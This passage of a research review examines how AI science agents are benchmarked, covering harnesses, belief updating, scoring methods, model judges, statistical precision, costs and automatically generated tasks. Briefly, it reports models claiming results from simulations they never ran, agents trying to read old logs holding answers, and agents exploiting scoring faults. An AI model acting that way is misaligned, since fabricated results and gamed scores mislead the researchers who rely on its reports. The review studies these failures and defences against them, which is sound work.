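The harness's 1.5% share also understates how much the harness mattered for GPT-OSS. That model never succeeded at modelling a molecule on a surface with ReAct but always succeeded with direct tool calls, and it had similar trouble with ReAct in several other domains. The team compared eight statistical models, but none lets the harness's effect differ between language models, so the 1.5% mostly leaves out an effect confined to GPT-OSS.

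Formatting errors probably explain much of this. GPT-OSS produced malformed responses in 41% of its runs, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4o and 0.5% for Claude, and the team deliberately did not correct them. The reasoning graphs come only from ReAct runs, so they describe GPT-OSS in a harness where it often failed for reasons unrelated to science.

Both harnesses were also very simple, with no separate planner and no organised record of hypotheses. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) gave such a record to agents running on GPT-5.5. The agents had to work out which crystal structures a fixed simulation program favours, and why. Each hypothesis has a probability, which the agent can change only by attaching evidence. The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is 0.8 or above, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or below.

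They used step labels based on Corral's to compare this agent with one that planned its work but had no such record. The planning agent spent 83% of its labelled steps on tests and none on belief updates. For the agent with the record, evidence led directly to a belief update 78% of the time. A harness can therefore get an agent to complete the cycle of testing and revising.

It is less clear whether this improves the science. The record has a tool for updating beliefs, so its updates are easy to count, while the planning agent may have revised its beliefs without writing that down. The comparison had only three runs of each kind and did not score the agents' answers. The agents also judged the quality of their own evidence. No hypothesis that began with a probability above 0.7 ended below 0.5, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the agents may not have tested the hypotheses they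 favoured hard enough. The base model still affected how the agents worked. In one of three runs with the older GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

### Older models and unreliable explanations

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other two models from 2025, so Corral's rates don't describe current systems. More recent research suggests that how well models revise their beliefs depends partly on whether they can reason at length before answering. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify invented proteins from experimental results. The prompt contained every probability needed to calculate the right degree of belief. With reasoning switched off, the models' final probability for the true protein was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal calculation that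 also chose its own experiments. Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal when its reasoning was switched on.

In a harder version, the calculation had no exact solution and required a simulation. Models that could only reason sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the ideal once it could run Python code. But Filbry and colleagues gave the models a complete list of hypotheses and the exact probability of each result. A chemist with an unknown solution has neither, and must decide whether a faint white solid is a real result or came from a dirty test tube. Some 2026 models also overreact to their data, so better arithmetic doesn't settle how agents behave in practice.

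Corral provides little evidence about reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer. Science News describes these models as untested on Corral. GPT-OSS does write out such steps, but its formatting errors make it a poor test of reasoning models.

Even perfect labels would describe only what an agent wrote. An agent may use a result without mentioning it, or write a sensible explanation for a choice it made on other grounds. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told Science News that it is impossible in general to tell whether a system solved a problem by reasoning or from memory. He and others have found that models can write correct steps and then give a wrong answer, and that models trained on nonsensical steps can still answer correctly.

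Tests that alter an agent's evidence, like those with shuffled gene-screen results, avoid this problem. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents often kept their original answer after the researchers withdrew or reversed the data behind it. Claude agents averaged 95% on ordinary accuracy but only 41% on a measure that also depends on whether answers follow the evidence. When the researchers hid the gene names, the agents responded more to reversed evidence, which suggests that they could analyse the data but had let prior knowledge override it.

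## Design trade-offs across the cases

Each test's designers chose what to hide from the agent, how quickly and cheaply results come back, what to compare the agent with, what to score and who scores it. The table shows these choices for the main cases.

| Test | Hidden mechanism | Speed and cost of feedback | Baseline | What is scored | Who grades | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | None | No feedback | Human experts | The chosen letter | Program | GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra |
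| SciGym | Removed reactions | Instant and free | Same models without experiments | Reactions and predicted curves | Program | Six from 2024 and 2025 |
| BoxingGym | Parameters of a probability model | Instant and free, but few experiments | Best of 100 random experiments | Experiments, predictions, explanation | Program, with a "novice" model | Six from 2025 or earlier |
| Shuffled gene screens | Which genes are hits | Recorded results, five rounds | Statistical methods, random picks | Hits found | Program | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small models |
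| ARIA's law worlds | About five invented rules per world | Simulated, 24 hours | None | Exact rules | Model judges | GPT and Gemini models to mid-2026 |
| ARIA's alloy task | How 40 compounds interact | Noisy, with a charge after 15 experiments | Purpose-built optimiser | Quality minus the charge | Program | Two GPT and two Gemini models |
| EurekaBench | Partly solved research problems | Simulator runs, 4 hours | Scientists' explanations | Constraints, predictions, insight | Program and two model judges | Seven from 2026 |
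| REE | None by design | A score for every attempt, 12 hours | Expert solution | Result on hidden cases | Program | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and two others |
| SlowLab | Crop and building | 180 simulated days per crop | Grower setting, Bayesian optimisation | Profit in unseen weather | Program | Three cheap models |
| LabBench | The laboratory's decision | No feedback | None | The next step | Gamow Labs, with yes-or-no criteria | Five from 2026 |
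| Liverpool catalysis | Real chemistry | A robot, 16 mixtures per batch | Team of chemists | Hydrogen produced | Instrument | GPT-5.1 |
| Corral | Varies, such as unknown ions | Instant and free, with limited samples | None | Answer and record of the run | Program and a labelling model | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B |

Only the Liverpool campaign used a real laboratory, and only SlowLab made the agent wait months of simulated time for a result. Ding and Feng compared SlowLab with seven similar tests and simulators. Only one of the seven also fully delays its outcomes: WOFOSTGym, a crop simulator with no language-model agents.

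### Real or invented science

Invented laws give the designer an exact answer that cannot be in any model's training data, but they make much of a scientist's knowledge useless, so success with them is weaker evidence about real research. Real problems keep that knowledge relevant but may already be in the training data. In EurekaBench, Geng and colleagues let agents search the web but blocked the papers each problem is based on. They acknowledge that a model may still have been trained on those papers.

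SlowLab combines the two by simulating randomly drawn sites under real historical weather. A model can use its training on greenhouses, but that training can't include the best policy for a site that didn't exist before the test.

Ding and Feng set the ranges for these random draws before they ran any method, and they didn't discard sites because of the results. When tasks are chosen by their results, the average score partly reflects how the tasks were chosen. Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models got wrong, and one of Corral's experiments kept tasks that agents sometimes solved.

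### One number or rich observations

Some environments return a single number, such as a yield, after each experiment. This makes it easy to compare an agent with Bayesian optimisation, because both receive the same information. But a low yield alone doesn't show what went wrong.

Detailed experimental results let an agent investigate problems with an experiment. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), agents request experiments in simulated versions of real laboratories. In successful runs, 36% of the requests did not match any step in the expert's route to the answer. Most of these were control experiments that the agents designed themselves. Three agents independently ran the same small pilot to find out whether a sample had clotted or lacked a reagent. They could have learned little from such a control if the environment had returned only a final score.

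The drawback is that the designer has to provide a realistic reply to every reasonable request, and the effort is wasted if agents don't use the replies. In SlowLab, readings from growing crops didn't improve any method's final policy.

### Result, explanation or process

Scoring only the result takes little effort and may be enough for an engineer who wants a good alloy. However, many tests reduce the result to a pass or a fail, which discards information. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) rescored published runs from eight agent benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the top ten agents had different contest scores but tied when Hu graded them only against the median human. In a new run of another benchmark, models with the same pass rate differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests measured and then discarded.

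Hu recommends a graded score based on the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's result and a dated reference. On this scale, doubling a program's speed earns the same credit whether the program started out slow or fast. Some reference points are guesses, however. *OWE-Bench* sets 100% at an exact answer for six tasks, at an engineering estimate for six, and slightly beyond the best known result for four. Scores are capped at 100%, even when an agent beats the estimate.

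Scoring explanations can show whether an agent understands its result, but the designers' list of questions determines which discoveries count. If graders score the process instead, they can separate a tested answer from a lucky one, but there may be several good ways to reach the answer. *TwinLab-Bench* compared successful runs with the expert's route in two groups of tasks. In 10 of 74 runs in one group and 6 of 30 in the other, the agent supported a key finding partly with a different kind of experiment from the expert's, so a grader who required the expert's experiments would have marked down sound work.

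*OWE-Bench* has a simpler check on the process. Agents can test their work on development cases, and a separate program scores it on hidden ones. If an agent scores 0.80 on the development cases and 0.65 on the hidden ones, the gap of 0.15 suggests it fitted its solution too closely to the cases it could see. This check needs no labels or judges, but it doesn't show why the agent overfitted.

### A program or a model judge

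A grading program gives the same answer the same mark every time, and it can check more than a final number. Edison Scientific, which develops AI research agents, has a biology benchmark called BixBench3. Its grading program compares 138 data files, such as tables of gene activity, with files from the published studies. But programs can also mark answers wrongly. Hu found that the score gaps between neighbouring agents in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, are smaller than the error caused by faults in its tests.

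A person or a model usually has to grade explanations. EurekaBench forbids its judges to rely on the agent's claims or their own prior knowledge, but experts still found some of the marks too generous.

Geng and colleagues also measured how closely the ranking of agents by prediction agrees with their ranking by insight, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. The agreement was 0.15 with either judge alone and 0.20 with the average of the two judges' marks. Averaging would raise the agreement if each judge made some random errors that partly cancelled out, so the judges' marks may be noisy, although a difference this small could also be chance.

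Asking the same judge several times reduces random errors too. Welleck had GPT-6 Astra judge each paper four times and passed a criterion only if at least three verdicts were positive. If each verdict has a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, this rule lowers the chance of wrongly passing a criterion to 0.4% and the chance of wrongly failing one to about 5%. In practice, a judge that misunderstands a method will probably do so all four times, and voting can't correct that.

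Bias in the judges needs other precautions. *TwinLab-Bench* hid the agents' names from its judge and shuffled the order of the runs, while EurekaBench used judges from two companies. Human experts can also score a sample of the same answers to show how far off the judges' scores are.

### Tight or generous budgets

A tight budget rewards agents that make good use of each experiment, while a generous one shows how far they can get. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, propose scoring the whole course of a run as well as its end. Let R(n) be the best result after n experiments out of N. Their efficiency score is

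(R(1) + R(2) + … + R(N)) / N.

Suppose two agents run ten experiments each and both reach a best result of 0.8. Agent A's best result is 0.2 after one experiment, 0.5 after two and 0.8 from the third onwards, so its efficiency is 0.71. Agent B's best result stays at 0.2 for five experiments and at 0.5 for three more before it reaches 0.8, so its efficiency is 0.41. If each experiment takes a week, A reaches 0.8 six weeks earlier.

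The number of evaluations allowed can also determine which method performs best. Yang and Cao compared four search methods on 12 programming tasks, with the same language model (Qwen3-Coder-480B) and 500 evaluations per run. Beam search often led early on, but other methods later caught up or overtook it.

With a large enough budget, an agent can raise its score by trying again. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found that simple retrying strategies did about as well on a coding test as the best elaborate agents of the time, one of which cost more than 50 times as much. They argue that every comparison of agents should therefore control for cost.

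A longer time limit doesn't help an agent that stops early. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) gave agents three hours for each research problem, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two GPT models ended most attempts within minutes. When the harness made agents continue, GPT-6.1 Sol solved seven problems instead of two, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved four instead of none. Each agent had only one attempt per problem, so chance may explain part of the gain.

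### Open or secret tasks

Outsiders can check published tasks for mistakes, as they did with Humanity's Last Exam, but developers can also train on them. OpenAI published ten of the 129 problems in *GeneBench Pro*, gave 50 to Artificial Analysis for independent testing and kept the other 69. On the full set, OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7% and the best model from another company scored 16.0%. Outsiders can judge the style of the problems from the ten published ones, but they can't check most of the problems behind those scores.

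When a program generates the tasks, designers can publish the program and keep only its starting numbers secret. Ding and Feng did this with SlowLab's test sites. They also published a digital fingerprint of the secret numbers, so anyone can later confirm that the numbers haven't changed.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that an agent meant for a wider range of work needs a broader held-out test. An agent that will only run greenhouses can be tested at new sites, but testing a claim about science in general requires whole fields that the developers never used.

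### How precise a score can be

Interactive tests usually have fewer tasks than exams, which makes their scores less precise. If an agent passes a share p of n tasks, and the tasks are a random sample of those it might face, the standard error of its pass rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

| Test | Standard error at a 50% pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 pass-or-fail tasks | √(0.25/26) = about 10 points | 31% to 69% |
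| 200 exam questions | √(0.25/200) = about 3.5 points | 43% to 57% |

Halving the sampling error in a benchmark's average score takes four times as many tasks. EurekaBench has only 26 problems, but it gives partial credit, so its error is smaller than that of a pass-or-fail test with the same number of problems and the same average score.

Two agents are easier to compare when they attempt the same tasks, because researchers can look only at the tasks where the results differ. On the 80 worlds of *Unsatz*, GPT-6 Astra solved 12 that Claude Fable 5.1 did not, and Claude solved two that Astra did not. If the agents were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen 1.3% of the time.

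The appropriate standard error also depends on the claim the score is meant to support. The simple formula gives Astra's score on *Unsatz* a standard error of about 5.5 points, but the paper reports 3.7. The smaller figure is calculated with the test's 20 domains held fixed, so it applies to new worlds in those domains and not to other areas of science.

### What runs cost and what repeats add

In EurekaBench, GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $24.62 per problem and GPT-5.6 Sol cost $2.23. Running all 26 problems once with Astra therefore costs about $640, and running them five times would cost about $3,200. A pass through GPQA Diamond costs far less, though it has more than seven times as many questions. In SlowLab, a campaign with both feedback conditions cost 5 to 8 cents with the cheap models.

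The highest-scoring model isn't always the best value. Among the leading models on BixBench3, the average cost ranges from $15.34 for Kimi K3 to $65.07 for Claude Fable 5.1. Kimi K3 scores 90% as high as the leader, Gemini 4 Argon, at about a quarter of the cost.

Running each task only once saves money but is risky, because the same agent may succeed one time and fail the next. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen3.5 models on four tasks in astrophysics and genomics. They varied the instructions, the time limit and other settings, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, some of the five runs finished and others did not. Time limits of 5 to 20 minutes may have made finishing partly a matter of luck. Wiedmann and colleagues conclude that reliable comparisons need about five runs.

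Stronger models' results also vary from run to run. In *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in one of three runs on a propylene task and Claude Opus 5.5 in two of three. If those were their true success rates, running each model once would produce a tie four times in nine and put Astra ahead one time in nine.

Repeated runs reduce this kind of error, but they can't make up for having few tasks. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on half of all possible tasks and a 20% chance on the rest:

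| Plan | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 26 random tasks, one run each | 26 | 9.8 points |
| 26 random tasks, five runs each | 130 | 6.9 points |
| 26 random tasks, unlimited runs | – | 5.9 points |
| 130 random tasks, one run each | 130 | 4.4 points |

For the same number of runs, new tasks reduce the error more than repeats do. But a new research task can take experts weeks to write, whereas a repeat needs only computing time. Repeats also show how reliable an agent is.

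Some reports include only the error that repeats can reduce. *RecurSciBench* (2026) calculates it as

SE = (1/N) × √(Σ sᵢ² / nᵢ),

where N is the number of tasks, nᵢ the number of runs on task i and sᵢ² the variance of their scores. This formula shows how much the average would change if the same agent repeated the same tasks. In one of its comparisons, an agent called EvoScientist scored 0.505 before it modified itself and 0.511 afterwards. The standard error of the difference is about 0.007, so even on the same tasks the gain could easily be chance.

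### Harness and age

Scores on interactive tests, like exam scores, depend on the harness and go out of date. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on the standard setup, at 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

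Scientific tests also age quickly. Terminal-Bench launched a set of 70 scientific computing tasks in August 2026, and the best agent, built on Claude Opus 5, solved 30.0%. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 78.1%, according to BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026), a developer's report on a new model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 22% both times, so the rise came from newer models, not an easier test.

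A harness that gives agents more help can lower their scores. *Interactive Benchmarking of Scientific Coding Agents for Spatial Transcriptomics Alignment* tested agents on aligning pairs of tissue slices that carry gene measurements. Agents averaged 0.428 with a basic prompt and 0.361 with a fuller prompt and ready-made software. The records showed that the extra help led agents to transform slices that were already aligned.

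Wiedmann and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave agents a specialist astronomy model that was worse than their own language models. A plain language model scored 96.7% on the astronomy questions, while the specialist scored 67.1%. The agents averaged 68.5%, presumably because many used the specialist instead of answering the questions themselves.

### Shortcuts

An interactive environment can reveal too much because it returns information. A reply may contain a detail that a real instrument would not provide, or an answer may remain in a file, as in the old logs that some of ARIA's agents tried to read. An agent may also exploit the scoring, raising its score without making progress on the science. Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers can unintentionally build shortcuts into their agents, especially when a benchmark has no proper held-out test.

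Some protections apply to almost any test. In SlowLab, a filter blocks messages that would reveal hidden facts about a site, and the software records every message. Ding and Feng replayed 12 campaigns on another computer and got identical results, so others can check what the agent saw and did. In *OWE-Bench*, the agent can't change its work once the separate grading program has it.

Hidden cases don't catch every shortcut. If the same flaw affects the development cases and the hidden ones, an agent that exploits it will score well on both, and the gap between the two scores will stay small, so someone still has to read the records of unusually good runs.

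Blocking access to the literature and existing software prevents some cheating, but it can also make a test less realistic, because scientists use both. The test also no longer measures whether the agent can use them well.

### Automatically generated tests

If models outgrow a test in months, experts may not be able to write new tasks fast enough. In AutoSciBench, Kim and colleagues use AI agents to write them:

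1. An agent proposes a concept, which states the field, the type of data and the skills to test.
2. It turns the concept into a recipe, which sets out what the question will reveal and what the solver must find in the data.
3. It builds the question, the data files and the answer.
4. Another agent attempts the task several times, and a judge rates how hard the task is and whether it has a clear answer.
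5. If the task is too easy or unclear, the writing agent revises the recipe or the concept. It also records lessons for later tasks.

One example asks for the crystal structure of CsPbBr₃, a compound of caesium, lead and bromine. The solver gets a file of ionic radii and a file of classification rules. It has to calculate the tolerance factor, which measures how well the ions fit together:

t = (r_Cs + r_Br) / (√2 × (r_Pb + r_Br)).

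With radii of 1.88, 1.19 and 1.96 ångströms for caesium, lead and bromine, the tolerance factor t is about 0.86. The solver also needs the ratio of the lead and bromine radii, which is about 0.61. Under the rules, these two values give the answer "distorted perovskite". But this compound is well known, so a model might answer correctly without opening the files. The solver's records can show this shortcut, and the writing agent can then redesign the task.

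In computational biology, solvers scored 22.4 percentage points lower on the generated tasks than on an existing benchmark, and in materials science they scored 25.5 points lower. The generated tasks also got higher quality ratings in both fields and in clinical imaging. However, the method revises tasks until solvers often fail, so the lower scores result from the procedure and don't show that agents are worse at science than the older tests suggested.

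The same selection may favour tasks with wrong reference answers, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. The judge should catch some of these errors, but it may make the same mistakes as the agent that wrote the tasks. Humans therefore need to check a random sample of the generated tasks, particularly from those that no solver got right.

### Environments as training grounds

An environment that scores attempts automatically can also be used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. *RSI-Forge* (2026) turns published papers into environments for this kind of training, each with a starter solution, development data and a held-out test. It also reimplements each paper's method as a baseline. Geng and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for testing their explanations and supporting their insights with experiments,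 which agents often failed to do on EurekaBench.

BenchFlow trained Feynman-0 Flash in this way on research tasks written by physicists, starting from GLM-5.3-Flash:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.3-Flash | Feynman-0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierPhysics (research projects) | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general computer tasks) | 35.8% | 37.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 51.6% | 56.1% |
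| GPQA Diamond | 89.5% | 89.8% |

BenchFlow concludes that the gains extend beyond physics. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Feynman-0 solved six tasks that GLM-5.3-Flash failed in BenchFlow's own run, five of them outside physics. But the 4.8% in the table comes from another group's run, which used a different harness and an 8-hour limit, while Feynman-0 had 24 hours, so some of the gain may come from the extra time. The FrontierPhysics score represents only four of 56 projects, and BenchFlow built both that benchmark and the training tasks, so the two may resemble each other. The gain on GPQA is less than one question.

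Once developers train a model on an environment, a high score there no longer shows that the model can handle new tasks. A scoring fault that would spoil one result in a test can also, in training, teach the model to exploit similar faults elsewhere. Environments used for training therefore need their own held-out tests, preferably written by other people.

### What a balanced set of tests would contain

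A high exam score can coexist with complete failure at longer projects. In BenchFlow's comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3% on GPQA Diamond and 0% on FrontierPhysics. GPT-5.6 Sol scores slightly lower on GPQA, at 94.1%, but 7.1% on FrontierPhysics. A balanced set would combine tests with different weaknesses:

| Part | What it adds |
|---|---|
| An exam with a checked answer key | Precise, cheap measurement of knowledge |
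| Many small worlds with invented laws | An exact check on whether the agent found the mechanism |
| Repeats of some tasks with shuffled results or hidden names | Evidence of whether the agent learns from experiments or relies on memory |
| A few partly solved research problems | A comparison with explanations that scientists value |
| A simulator with slow results and lasting commitments | A test of planning |
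| A small number of real experiments | Surprises and faults that simulators leave out |

Each part should have a simple statistical baseline with the same background knowledge as the agent and, where possible, a human baseline with the same time and tools. Every model should run in both a common harness and the one that suits it best, because changing the harness can affect scores as much as changing the model. Some tasks should stay private, and run records for the public ones should be open to inspection.

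The results should also be reported separately rather than averaged. An agent that scores 90% on predictions and 10% on explanations has the same average as one that scores 50% on both, but a laboratory would use the two agents for different work.

To keep costs down, researchers could run the exam and the small worlds on every new model, and save the research problems and real experiments for the few that do well. They should still run the expensive tests on some models that do badly on the cheap ones, to check whether good agents are failing the cheap tests.
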